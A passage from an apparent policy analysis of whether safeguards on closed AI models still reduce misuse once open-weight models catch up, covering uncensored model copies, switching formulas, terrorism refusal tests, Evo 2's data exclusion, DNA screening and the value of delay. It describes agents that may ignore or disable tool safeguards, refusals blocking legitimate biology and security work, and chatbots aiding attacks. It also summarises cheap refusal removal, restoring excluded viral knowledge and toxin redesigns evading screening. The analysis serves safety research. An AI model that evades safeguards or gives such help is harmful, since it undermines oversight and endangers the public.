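Filtering can make a model less valuable commercially, because it removes dangerous knowledge that legitimate customers such as vaccine researchers may need. A developer could train one full and one filtered model, but that would nearly double the cost of pretraining. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They train one model with a shared core and several small modules, each of which learns a sensitive subject such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. Deleting a module leaves a model much like one that was never trained on that subject. A developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers and publish the weights without the sensitive modules.

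In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting the modules worked about as well as filtering the training data, and both methods separated subjects better as the models grew. Modules did better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half the training data labelled, deleting the modules left the model as good at the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. But a good deal of knowledge still leaked into the core. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, also confined knowledge to removable parts of a model, and got a better trade-off than filtering with some extra computation.

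Neither result shows that hacking skill can be removed. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on academic papers and measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could hack computer systems. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible where dangerous and useful skills overlap heavily.

### Weak defaults and casual misuse

Even weak refusals can stop someone who uses a model as published and gives up when it refuses. They help less when the model rarely refuses, as with GLM-5.3, and they don't stop someone who downloads a copy that doesn't refuse.

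Such altered models are easy to find. Casper found roughly 7,000 by searching Hugging Face for two words that people use to label them. Other counts differ because researchers search and classify differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models published between January 2024 and March 2026, or 12,360 entries including copies and related files. New originals appeared at about 89 a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month after that. 10a Labs discarded 30% of its own search results, so Casper's figure probably includes some irrelevant models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that gpt-oss alone had hundreds of altered versions within months, though they think it far too early to dismiss built-in safeguards.

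Deleting altered models from hosting sites has limited effect because other users have usually copied them. On average, people repackaged each altered model 2.4 times in compressed formats that need less hardware. Three accounts made 52% of these copies, so acting against a few distributors would achieve more than pursuing the thousand or so people who alter the models.

Casual users don't necessarily use the most capable altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications built to work with altered models, a quarter of them explicitly malicious. The number of applications grew as altered models became easier to install, not as more models appeared. One easily installed family powered 30% of the applications, and 41% of altered models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. These figures cover only public sites, and an AI model did the classifying without human checks, but they suggest that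 many casual users choose convenience over capability. Refusals in the largest open-weight models may therefore delay these users until someone offers an altered copy that is cheap and easy to run.

Filtering would protect against casual misuse for longer, at least in biology. Someone who downloaded an altered copy of a filtered model would get one that complied with harmful requests but lacked the information to answer them usefully.

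## Whether malicious users switch when a closed model refuses

Some malicious users clearly prefer open-weight models, but no good measurement exists of how many turn to one after a closed model refuses them. The strongest evidence of a preference concerns people who make child sexual abuse imagery, whose needs differ from those of hackers or terrorists. In one well-documented case, a defender, the hosting company Hugging Face, switched after a refusal.

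### Counting the users who switch

The value of a refusal depends on how many refused users look for a substitute, how many find one they can run, and how well they then do. A simple formula combines these:

net reduction = block rate × (1 − share who switch × relative success after switching)

The net reduction is the fall in successful misuse compared with the same closed model without safeguards. Relative success is the success rate of people who switch, divided by the rate they would have had with the unguarded closed model.

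Suppose 100 users would succeed at misuse without safeguards, and safeguards block 90% of them. If 80% of the 90 blocked users look for a substitute and five in eight of those find one they can run, 45 switch. If they succeed 60% as often with the substitute, 27 of them succeed. Adding the 10 who were never blocked gives 37 successes instead of 100, a net reduction of 63%.

| Block rate | Share who switch | Relative success | Net reduction |
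|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | | 90% |
| 90% | 50% | 60% | 63% |
| 99% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 90% | 25% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 50% | 100% | 45% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 9% |

Once the filters are good, making them stricter helps less than making substitutes harder to use. Raising the block rate from 90% to 99% increases the share of misuse prevented by only six percentage points, while halving the share of refused users who switch increases it by about 14. The formula also shows that safeguards can keep some value after an open-weight model has fully caught up. If half of the refused users never switch, a 90% block rate still prevents 45% of the misuse.

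The formula covers only people who try the closed model first. Someone who starts with an open-weight model never encounters the closed model's safeguards, so those safeguards can't reduce that person's misuse.

### Many misusers may not need to switch

The 90% block rate in the example is too high for some kinds of misuse. On 18 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, writes that the plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. The finding doesn't include a block rate, but it means a determined user of any of the four might have had no reason to switch to an open-weight model.

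Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, tested refusals more systematically in a pilot described in CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single message with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they warned about the danger and then supplied the content.

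Models complied with 17% of requests when the testers declared a harmful purpose and 42% when they claimed to be researchers, although the technical content was the same. A malicious user whose request is refused may therefore find it easier to make up a more acceptable reason than to install another model.

Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, so these percentages aren't block rates for closed models. Claude was among the safest in the pilot, but so was Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test.

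A low block rate also makes switching harder to observe. If closed models rarely refuse malicious users, few will switch, even if most would switch after a refusal. Stronger safeguards could therefore push many more of them towards open-weight models than past behaviour suggests.

### What misusers are known to have used

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. CTC Sentinel reports that they involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The variety of tools suggests that terrorists don't depend on one provider, but it doesn't show that anyone changed tools after a refusal. The count also lags, because many cases come from arrests and prosecutions for conduct months or years earlier.

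Members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, seem to have used chatbots for ordinary practical problems. Ingram's *The handler was the app* summarises a study by Juelich based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. In one account, fighters kept dying at the trenches around Nigerian military bases. A commander told a chatbot what motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump, and it gave him steps to follow. Mechanics tuned the motorcycles, the riders practised, and the fighters took the base.

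A filter would struggle to recognise that request as malicious, because a stunt rider might ask the same thing. Every model blocks almost none of this kind of misuse, so the lag between closed and open-weight models hardly matters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts more such opportunism as AI becomes part of everyday software.

Saxe cites several hacking cases that companies have documented. Anthropic described criminals and a spying campaign that used AI agents to carry out much of an intrusion. CrowdStrike, a security company, found attackers using AI to write implants, which are malicious programs left on a victim's machine, and the systems that control them. Google found attackers using AI to write one-off scripts during an operation. These cases show that some capable attackers were willing to use AI, in Anthropic's cases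 even on a service that could record what they did, but not what those attackers did after losing access.

It is hard to tell from a closed provider's threat reports whether malicious users switch to another model after a refusal, because the provider sees only its own users. When it bans an account, the person behind it may give up, open another account, move to a rival or download an open-weight model. The provider's records look the same whether the person gives up, moves to a rival or downloads a model, and even a new account may be hard to connect to the old one.

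The resulting bias can be large. Suppose 600 criminals use closed models and 400 use open-weight models on their own machines. Closed providers catch 200 of the 600, and nobody catches any of the 400. Anyone relying on the providers' reports would conclude that criminals use only closed models. If 100 of the criminals who were caught then moved to open-weight models, half of all the criminals would be using them, but the reports would look the same.

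Security firms see the malicious code and the traces left on a victim's network, but these often don't reveal which model the attacker used, or whether they used one at all. Better evidence could come from devices that police seize, or from providers and hosting companies comparing the accounts they have banned. 10a Labs found malicious applications built on altered open-weight models, but this doesn't show that the people who built them had used closed models before.

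### Sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, has observed that perpetrators use open models as their "tool of choice" for generating it. Casper cites the foundation's explanation that perpetrators can work offline on their own devices, where there are few opportunities to moderate content or detect a crime. This is direct evidence that a group of serious offenders prefers models that are hard to monitor.

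But these offenders have unusually good reasons to use open models and find it unusually easy to do so. Open image models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, whereas the open-weight models that are best at hacking need a server. The image is also the finished product, and the offender can judge it at a glance and try again. Someone who asks a model for a laboratory procedure still has to carry it out and may not notice a mistake until the procedure fails.

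These offenders also risk more from logging than hackers do, because a single stored image can be proof of a serious crime, while many of a hacker's requests look like ordinary programming. The offenders' preference for open models also doesn't show how many tried a closed model first.

The pattern is most likely to carry over to misuse that a small model can do well, such as writing scam messages or propaganda. It is less likely to hold for long intrusions or biological weapons, where the strongest models still have a clear advantage. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, forecasts that freely available models will drive many of the risks from violence by non-state groups, but this is not a record of what such groups have used.

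### What makes switching hard, and for whom

Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of hardware. According to Saxe, GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, which are Nvidia chips for data centres. Compressed versions need less, but models that fit on a home computer are further behind closed models.

Removing the refusals is much cheaper. CTC Sentinel reports that researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to about 1% for less than $200, using a single graphics card. Another method edits the weights directly, needs no training data, and has worked on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. However, removing the refusals can make a large model less capable, which lowers the relative success of people who switch to it.

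Habit also keeps people from switching. CTC Sentinel notes that businesses have been slow to adopt AI and that terrorist organisations aren't obviously quicker to change. Earlier research found that terrorists have favoured technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. CTC Sentinel argues that a frontier model that runs on private hardware and doesn't refuse requests fits this description. This is convincing for small models, but a model that needs eight data-centre chips is neither cheap nor simple for a cell of five people.

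The hosted copies that Saxe expects criminals to sell would change that. CTC Sentinel calls the size of the largest models a "logistics barrier" that disappears once an operator in a permissive country offers anyone with an account a model that doesn't refuse requests. Unlike a legitimate host, a criminal one would have little reason to ban customers, but it could still keep their requests and use them for blackmail or give them to the police after an arrest.

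*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests describing misusers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Skill, infrastructure and money largely determine who can switch to a self-hosted model, but they matter less when someone else hosts the model. Subject knowledge affects how well misusers do after switching, because they have to notice the weaker model's mistakes. The following table applies the formula to three kinds of misuser, using guessed values.

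| Misuser | Block rate | Self-hosting only: share who switch, relative success | Net reduction | Cheap hosted access: share who switch, relative success | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone opportunist | 90% | 10%, 40% | 86% | 50%, 80% | 54% |
| Small criminal group | 80% | 50%, 70% | 52% | 80%, 90% | 22% |
| State hacking group | 50% | 90%, 95% | 7% | 90%, 95% | 7% |

The numbers are invented, but the ordering is plausible. Commey likewise assumes that sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than opportunists. Hosted access matters most to people who are willing to switch but can't run a large model themselves. It changes little for state groups, which have the staff and hardware to run their own models.

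If most attempts come from opportunists, safeguards may prevent the great majority of attempts while barely slowing the groups able to do the most damage.

### Privacy and peak ability

Saxe argues that attackers care more about working unobserved than about having the best model. Before GLM-5.2, an attacker who wanted a strong AI agent had to use a closed service, set up fake accounts and find prompts that got past the refusals. Even if this worked, the provider kept a record, so a later investigation could expose the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents in the months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025.

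Anyone who could run GLM-5.2 privately no longer faced that risk. On this view, the important date is when an open-weight model becomes good enough for long tasks, which may be well before it matches the best closed model.

A weaker model can be the better choice for an attacker. Suppose an attacker would complete 60 of 100 operations with a closed model, but the provider's logs would later expose 20 of those 60, leaving 40 undetected. A private open-weight model that completed only 45 would then be more useful, as long as nothing else exposed the attacker. An attacker who reasoned this way would leave the closed model without waiting for a refusal.

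If Saxe is right, test scores understate how well people do after switching. Monitoring would also deter skilled attackers more than refusals do, but only until a good enough private model appeared.

The argument is plausible, but Saxe infers the deterrent effect of logging from how little AI-driven hacking was visible. Attackers may instead have been slow to adopt agents, or may have used them without being noticed. Anthropic's cases show that logging didn't deter everyone. The terrorism prosecutions that cite an AI model also suggest this, although people who used private models probably left less evidence for prosecutors to cite.

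It is also unclear how capable an open-weight model must be before malicious users switch to it. Saxe relied on reports that GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but in the British and American government tests it performed closer to Opus 4.6 and stalled on a long attack. One reader of Saxe's essay was surprised that attackers hadn't taken up DeepSeek's V4 models as they had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The reader suggested that large models were still difficult to run and that outside hosts might be monitoring their users. This is one person's impression, but it fits the view that private access has to be easy, not just possible, for attackers to switch.

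### The defender who switched

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face by uploading a dataset rigged to run commands on its servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), after detecting the intrusion, its staff first tried to work out what the attacker had done by sending the logs to leading models through commercial APIs. The logs contained real attack commands and exploit code, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

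Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Fortune (2026) reports that the model analysed more than 17,000 logs. The company used the results to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Switching was about as easy for Hugging Face as it could be for anyone, because the company had the hardware and expertise and its business is distributing open models. It also has a commercial interest in telling the story. A hospital in the same position probably couldn't have switched. But a well-equipped attacker could have switched just as quickly, and the incident shows that GLM-5.2 was good enough for at least one demanding security task.

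The formula also applies to defenders whose requests are refused. Suppose filters block 20% of legitimate security requests, a quarter of the blocked defenders switch, and they do 80% as well with the substitute. The filters then prevent 16% of the useful work. If attackers switch more readily than defenders, a filter that blocks both at the same rate hinders defence more than attack.

Identity checks could reduce this problem by giving known security teams a version with fewer refusals, provided they enrol before they need it. Hugging Face instead advises having a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident" on one's own infrastructure, as quoted by SC Media. This avoids refusals and keeps stolen credentials and other sensitive data in-house. The need to protect this data would remain a reason to use an open-weight model even if filters improved.

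### Predictions about a first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Juelich and two co-authors, was published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about a first major terrorist attack using AI. They define a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That is far above the typical case so far, since Tech Against Terrorism's tracker links its 30-odd plots and attacks to an average of about two deaths each.

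In an interview titled *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper predicted that such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. If so, people planning the worst attacks will mostly avoid the best safeguards or fail to get past them, then find help elsewhere. That help could come from a rival closed model, so the prediction could come true without an open-weight model.

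Almost no outcome would count against the prediction, because any closed model that had helped with an attack would look poorly safeguarded afterward. The prediction would be much easier to test if someone listed the well-safeguarded models in advance, using a published measure such as the share of dangerous requests they refuse. Investigators would also have to find out which model the attackers used, and a model running on the attackers' own hardware would leave no provider records to check.

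## Open scientific models outside the reach of general-purpose safeguards

Researchers train specialised biology models on proteins or DNA, and often publish them for anyone to use. Some of the most capable AI models in biology were public from the day they were announced. Open models may not lag behind closed ones at all in these capabilities, because no closed model had them first. In that case, safeguards on general-purpose models like Claude and ChatGPT matter only for people who need a general-purpose model's help to use the specialised one.

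### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure predictors such as AlphaFold predict the shape from the chain. Design tools work in the other direction. RFdiffusion proposes a shape that should, for example, attach to a chosen target, and ProteinMPNN suggests a chain that should fold into that shape. Drug researchers use both kinds of tool to look for new treatments.

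Genome models predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as language models predict text. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers gave a genome model called Evo part of a common bacterial gene and had it complete the rest, in what they called an "autocomplete" task. Because genome models learn which sequences are likely in nature, they can also help predict whether a mutation will do damage.

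Protein and genome models usually receive only a sequence or a structure, so they can't infer a user's purpose and refuse a request as a language model can. They are also much smaller than the leading language models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, and even the largest took only about a hundredth of the computing needed to train a frontier language model. A university group can therefore afford to build one.

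### Why there may be no lag

Universities built most of the biological models in Epoch AI's survey. Academics publish their models partly so that others can build on them, and about one in five of the surveyed models was an adaptation of an earlier one. The ESM-2 family of protein models was the basis for 58. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) gives a similar reason for releasing Evo 2's weights, code and training data: to speed up the study and design of biological systems.

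Some developers keep control of a model, but others can catch up quickly. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the AlphaFold 3 web server does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black point out in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that three MIT graduate students needed only four months to build Boltz-1, an open-source model that matches AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

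Good data can be much harder to replace than the model trained on it. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The public collection of protein structures it was trained on took decades and about $12 billion to assemble.

Epoch AI found that 23% of these models had public weights, 46% had public training data and 58% had public code for running them. A small model with public code and data may be easy to rebuild even if its weights aren't public. Only 3.8% of the models were available solely through an API, where the developer could monitor their use.

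### How few models have safeguards

Epoch AI's survey extends one from 2024 and covers 1,196 models released since September of that year. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, which Epoch AI included because they can do biology. Of the frontier language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of all other models, or about 17.

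Nearly all the protected language models filtered requests or answers during use, but only about one of the 17 other models did. About six of the 17 relied on leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. Developers had documented a risk assessment for 2.5% of all the models.

Many of the 98% of biological models in which Epoch AI found no safeguards could do little harm, and Epoch AI did not judge which ones needed protection. The team behind Protein Set Transformer, a model trained on viruses, judged its risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. Epoch AI may also have missed some safeguards, since a language model extracted most of the information. People checked only the 72 models that Epoch AI considered notable and any others for which the language model had reported a safeguard. On the other hand, Epoch AI counted safeguards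 even if users could easily remove them.

### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2 is the best-studied attempt to build a safeguard into an open biological model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed it with the chipmaker Nvidia and several universities. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes it as the largest fully open biological model when it was released in February 2025. Its training data contained 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the paired letters of the genetic code, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

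Evo 2's developers left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as humans, other animals and plants). This worked at first. When people prompted the model for sequences of human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

The exclusion was less effective once researchers altered the model. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that a small amount of further training on some excluded viruses also improved the model's predictions for closely related ones. The improvement was much smaller for more distant relatives, and not significant in one of two tests.

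Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could rank mutations in human viruses by their effects. They scored each model by the correlation between its ranking and laboratory measurements, with 1 being a perfect match. The released model scored 0.03 and the retrained one 0.16, close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. But without any retraining, they extracted predictions from the released model's internal state that were almost as good as the retrained model's. The released model therefore had some of the relevant knowledge despite the exclusion, even though its ordinary output did not show it.

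A correlation of 0.16 is weak, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the remaining abilities are limited and not readily usable for harm. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that the safeguard is fragile than that Evo 2 is dangerous.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues tested the exclusion separately, and they too partly restored what it had removed. That work took an expert several weeks. In March 2026, a member of Righetti's team repeated it in a weekend using Claude Code, for about $760. She had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology.

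The retrained model clearly improved on the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on viruses held back for testing was smaller and could have been due to chance. The engineer had access to published work that Black and colleagues lacked, so the agent did not account for all the time saved. Righetti and colleagues think the actual risk is low, because other public models already predict harmful properties of viruses better than the retrained Evo 2 does.

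Claude Code never refused or asked what the work was for. A closed model's safeguards could have made a difference here, but nothing triggered them, perhaps because the task looked like ordinary machine-learning work. Righetti and colleagues recommend that developers of general-purpose models test whether their models give this kind of help and consider limiting it to vetted users.

Leaving data out of training seems to have protected Evo 2 less than it protected the language models in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies measured different things, so the size of the difference is unknown. One plausible reason is that related viruses have similar genomes, so a model that learns about one also learns about others.

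### Agents that operate the tools

Using a specialised model usually takes skill in both biology and programming. The user has to choose the right tool, prepare the input, fix errors and interpret the output. A general-purpose agent can do some of this for them.

RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether agents based on seven leading language models could choose the right biological tool for a job (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*). Many scored about 80% when the question described the function needed, such as designing a protein. All did worse when they had to work out what was needed from a realistic research scenario.

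The agents were less dependable when they had to run the tools. Most completed the tasks at least sometimes, but few did so every time. Many failures came from mishandling data, and giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably help. A user who could not recognise a bad result would often have been misled.

Newer models may do better. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein-design work from start to finish. Keeping a tool private also offers less protection if an agent can rebuild it from its published description.

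Closed models often refused in the RAND tests, especially when a task involved viral proteins. These refusals restore the lag for people who lack the skill to run the tools themselves. If a research group publishes a powerful design tool in January, an expert can misuse it at once, but a novice needs an agent to run it. If only closed agents are good enough and they refuse, the novice has to wait for an open-weight agent of similar ability. If that takes seven months, safeguards on closed models delay the novice until August.

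Safeguards inside the specialised tool would not solve this problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable these safeguards. The forum, an industry body for frontier model developers, therefore recommends protections at several points, including the agent, the tool and the companies that make DNA.

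### General models that design proteins themselves

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do part of the protein design work using reasoning and ordinary code, without a specialised model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the results of laboratory tests of whether each protein attached to its target.

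| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| Redesigned binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The first task was the hardest because GPT-6.2 had to design a new shape instead of changing a protein that already worked. GPT-6.2 designed only the shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19%, though that figure comes from a separate experiment.

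On this task, the closed general model is catching up with the open specialised tool. If GPT-6.2 refused to design a protein, an expert could use RFdiffusion instead and might get better results. The refusal would matter more to someone who can describe what they want in plain English but can't run RFdiffusion.

Closed models may soon overtake open scientific models at protein design. On MotifBench, a computer-based test of building proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the test's standard, compared with 27.8% for the open model RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed this advantage in a laboratory. If it holds up, a closed model will be the best at protein design, and its safeguards will guard against misuse of that extra ability until an open model catches up.

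### Screening DNA orders

A dangerous design can do harm only once somebody makes it. Most people who want a particular piece of DNA order it from a synthesis company, and many of these companies screen their orders. Screening software looks for sequences related to known dangerous ones, and the company may also check the customer. Hall explains that most routine orders pass automatically, while a worrying sequence or customer can lead to a human review. Screening works the same way whether the design came from an open model, a closed one or no model at all.

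Screening by DNA companies is weak because it relies on resemblance. A design tool can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function, so the new version may no longer look like the original. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues redesigned a known toxin this way and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Virtually all the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025). A White House biosecurity official who saw their paper advised them not to distribute it.

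The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), appeared in *Science* two years later. Wittmann and colleagues used open-source design software to create variants of many proteins of concern, then ran them through the screening tools that DNA companies use. Thousands of the variants went undetected. The researchers worked with the companies to update the screening tools before publishing.

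Donlon reports for the engineering site GlobalSpec that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, meaning the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to keep working. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would have functioned. They withheld the most sensitive data from the public paper, but other scientists can apply for it through IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that checks who is asking and why.

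The study is good evidence that screening can adapt when its operators get an early warning, but weaker evidence about entirely new proteins, because the software still looks for relatives of known threats. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting future proteins of concern a significant challenge. Better software also doesn't help at companies that don't use it, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes screening as uneven across the industry.

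### What restrictions would cost science

Developers could also keep the riskiest models closed and give access only to verified researchers, but this would rule out some useful work. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) used Evo 2's internal state to detect genes that make bacteria resistant to drugs. Their best detector would rank a stretch of DNA with such genes above one without them about 98% of the time. They did this at a hackathon and needed access to the model's internals, which APIs rarely give. A long application might have deterred a team like theirs.

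Refusals already slow biologists down. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one bioengineer who described the daily experience of using frontier AI as "one of frustration". Access rules can also favour well-connected institutions. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, support holding back some models while defenders prepare, but warn that companies could use the pause to protect their market. They want developers to name the dangerous capability in advance, set conditions for ending the restriction, and let public-health laboratories and scientists abroad use the restricted models.

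Restricting access to data is most promising before the data is published. Evo 2's developers could exclude viral genomes from their training set, but not from public databases. Righetti and colleagues favour identity checks for access to new datasets on viruses likely to cause pandemics. If good data is the main bottleneck, these checks could delay dangerous models more than any safeguard in the weights. They would also slow vaccine researchers, who need the same data.

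Of these measures, screening seems to give the most protection for the burden it imposes, because it leaves the models open and most customers would hardly notice it. Managed access is harder to justify for biological models in general, but it makes sense for the few that would give experts a dangerous new ability. Developers would have to identify those models before publishing the weights, and very few currently test for such abilities.

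### Laboratory skill as the main barrier

Many biologists doubt that better designs would much help someone who cannot carry them out. *From prompts to genomes* explains that a plausible genome sequence is not yet a working organism. A virus also has to copy itself, package its genome and suit its host. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* adds that agents still struggle with hands-on laboratory work and open-ended troubleshooting. The 2025 trial in which AI gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory supports this view.

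But skilled people exist, and specialised models are built for them. *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings* (McPhillips, August 2026) reports that scientists used AI to create working viruses unlike any known in nature. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and could lead to new treatments for infections. They show that an expert team can already use a genome model's output to make working viruses.

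The barrier may also be falling for less skilled people. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, leading models matched or beat PhD biologists on the computer-based parts of well-documented procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. Automated laboratories that accept orders online could do some of the manual work. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* therefore predicts that the greatest near-term risk will come from well-funded groups that can combine agents with automated equipment, rather than from lone novices.

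Lack of laboratory skill is probably still the main barrier for novices, but it does little to stop trained teams, who also need a closed model's help least. Little is known about how much specialised models would add to what these teams can already do. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that general-purpose models have now been tested with several biology benchmarks and a randomised trial, while basic measurements of specialised models are still missing.

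## How much a delay is worth

Three numbers give a first estimate of what a delay is worth. They are the harm that would follow each year if anyone could use a capability freely (h), the share of that harm that safeguards stop (s), and the years until open-weight models catch up (L). Safeguards then avert

averted harm = h × s × L

Suppose unrestricted use of a new hacking skill would cause $1 billion of damage a year, safeguards stop 80% of it, and the lag is six months. The safeguards prevent $400 million of damage. If everyone then switches to an open-weight model, damage rises to $1 billion a year, so the five-year total falls only from $5 billion to $4.6 billion. The saving comes once for each skill. If closed models gained two such skills a year, each with its own six-month lag, safeguards would prevent $800 million of damage a year.

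The same $1 billion could represent a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. In that case, the safeguards lower the chance of catastrophe once, by 0.4 percentage points.

This calculation leaves out what defenders do with the six months. If the delay makes defences 30% more effective for two years, it averts another $600 million. This counts only work that the delay speeds up or makes possible. If defenders would have fixed the same flaws by the same date without the delay, it saves only the first $400 million. If restrictions instead keep good tools from defenders and make defences 30% less effective for two years, the $600 million loss outweighs the $400 million saving.

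### Different waits for attackers and defenders

The simple formula assumes that everyone gets a substitute on the same day. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers find one at a constant rate λS and ordinary defenders at a constant rate λD. Each group's rate is the sum of the rates for separate routes, such as theft and distillation, and its average wait is one divided by that sum. With the illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43.

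If the developer released the model openly at once, neither group would have to wait. Commey compares the two cases by the total time each group has the capability, counting later years for less. Under restriction, a group with rate λ has it for

discounted time = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

where ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. This gives attackers 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, while immediate release would give each group 2.86. Restriction costs attackers about nine months and defenders about eleven, so attackers end up two months better off relative to defenders. Because the discounted time rises with λ, restriction gives attackers a relative advantage exactly when λS is greater than λD. That is only an average. With these rates, defenders still find a substitute first 42% of the time.

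Restriction that delays attackers by nine months and defenders by eleven gives attackers a relative advantage, but it may still do more good than harm. That depends on how much damage attackers would have done without the delay and how much defenders would have prevented.

The capability that release adds for each group decays as exp(−λt). The table shows how much is left after time t, as a share of the model's full usefulness to that group.

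| Time after release | Added for attackers (λS = 0.95) | Added for defenders (λD = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | 68% | 76% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% |

If the model is equally useful to both groups, release always adds more for defenders, because they would have waited longer for a substitute. With other values, release can add more for attackers. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, so release has added slightly more for them after a year. In another, defenders find substitutes faster, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2 for attackers, and release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders.

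### The chance of a useful head start

A developer can also create a defender-first window by giving selected defenders a model before releasing it to the public at time τ. This protects people only if defenders find the flaws, write the fixes and install them before the public release or before attackers get a substitute, whichever comes first.

Commey assumes that defenders finish this work at a constant rate μ, so that it takes 1/μ years on average. The chance that they finish around time t is proportional to μ × exp(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute then is exp(−λS × t). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times from zero to τ gives

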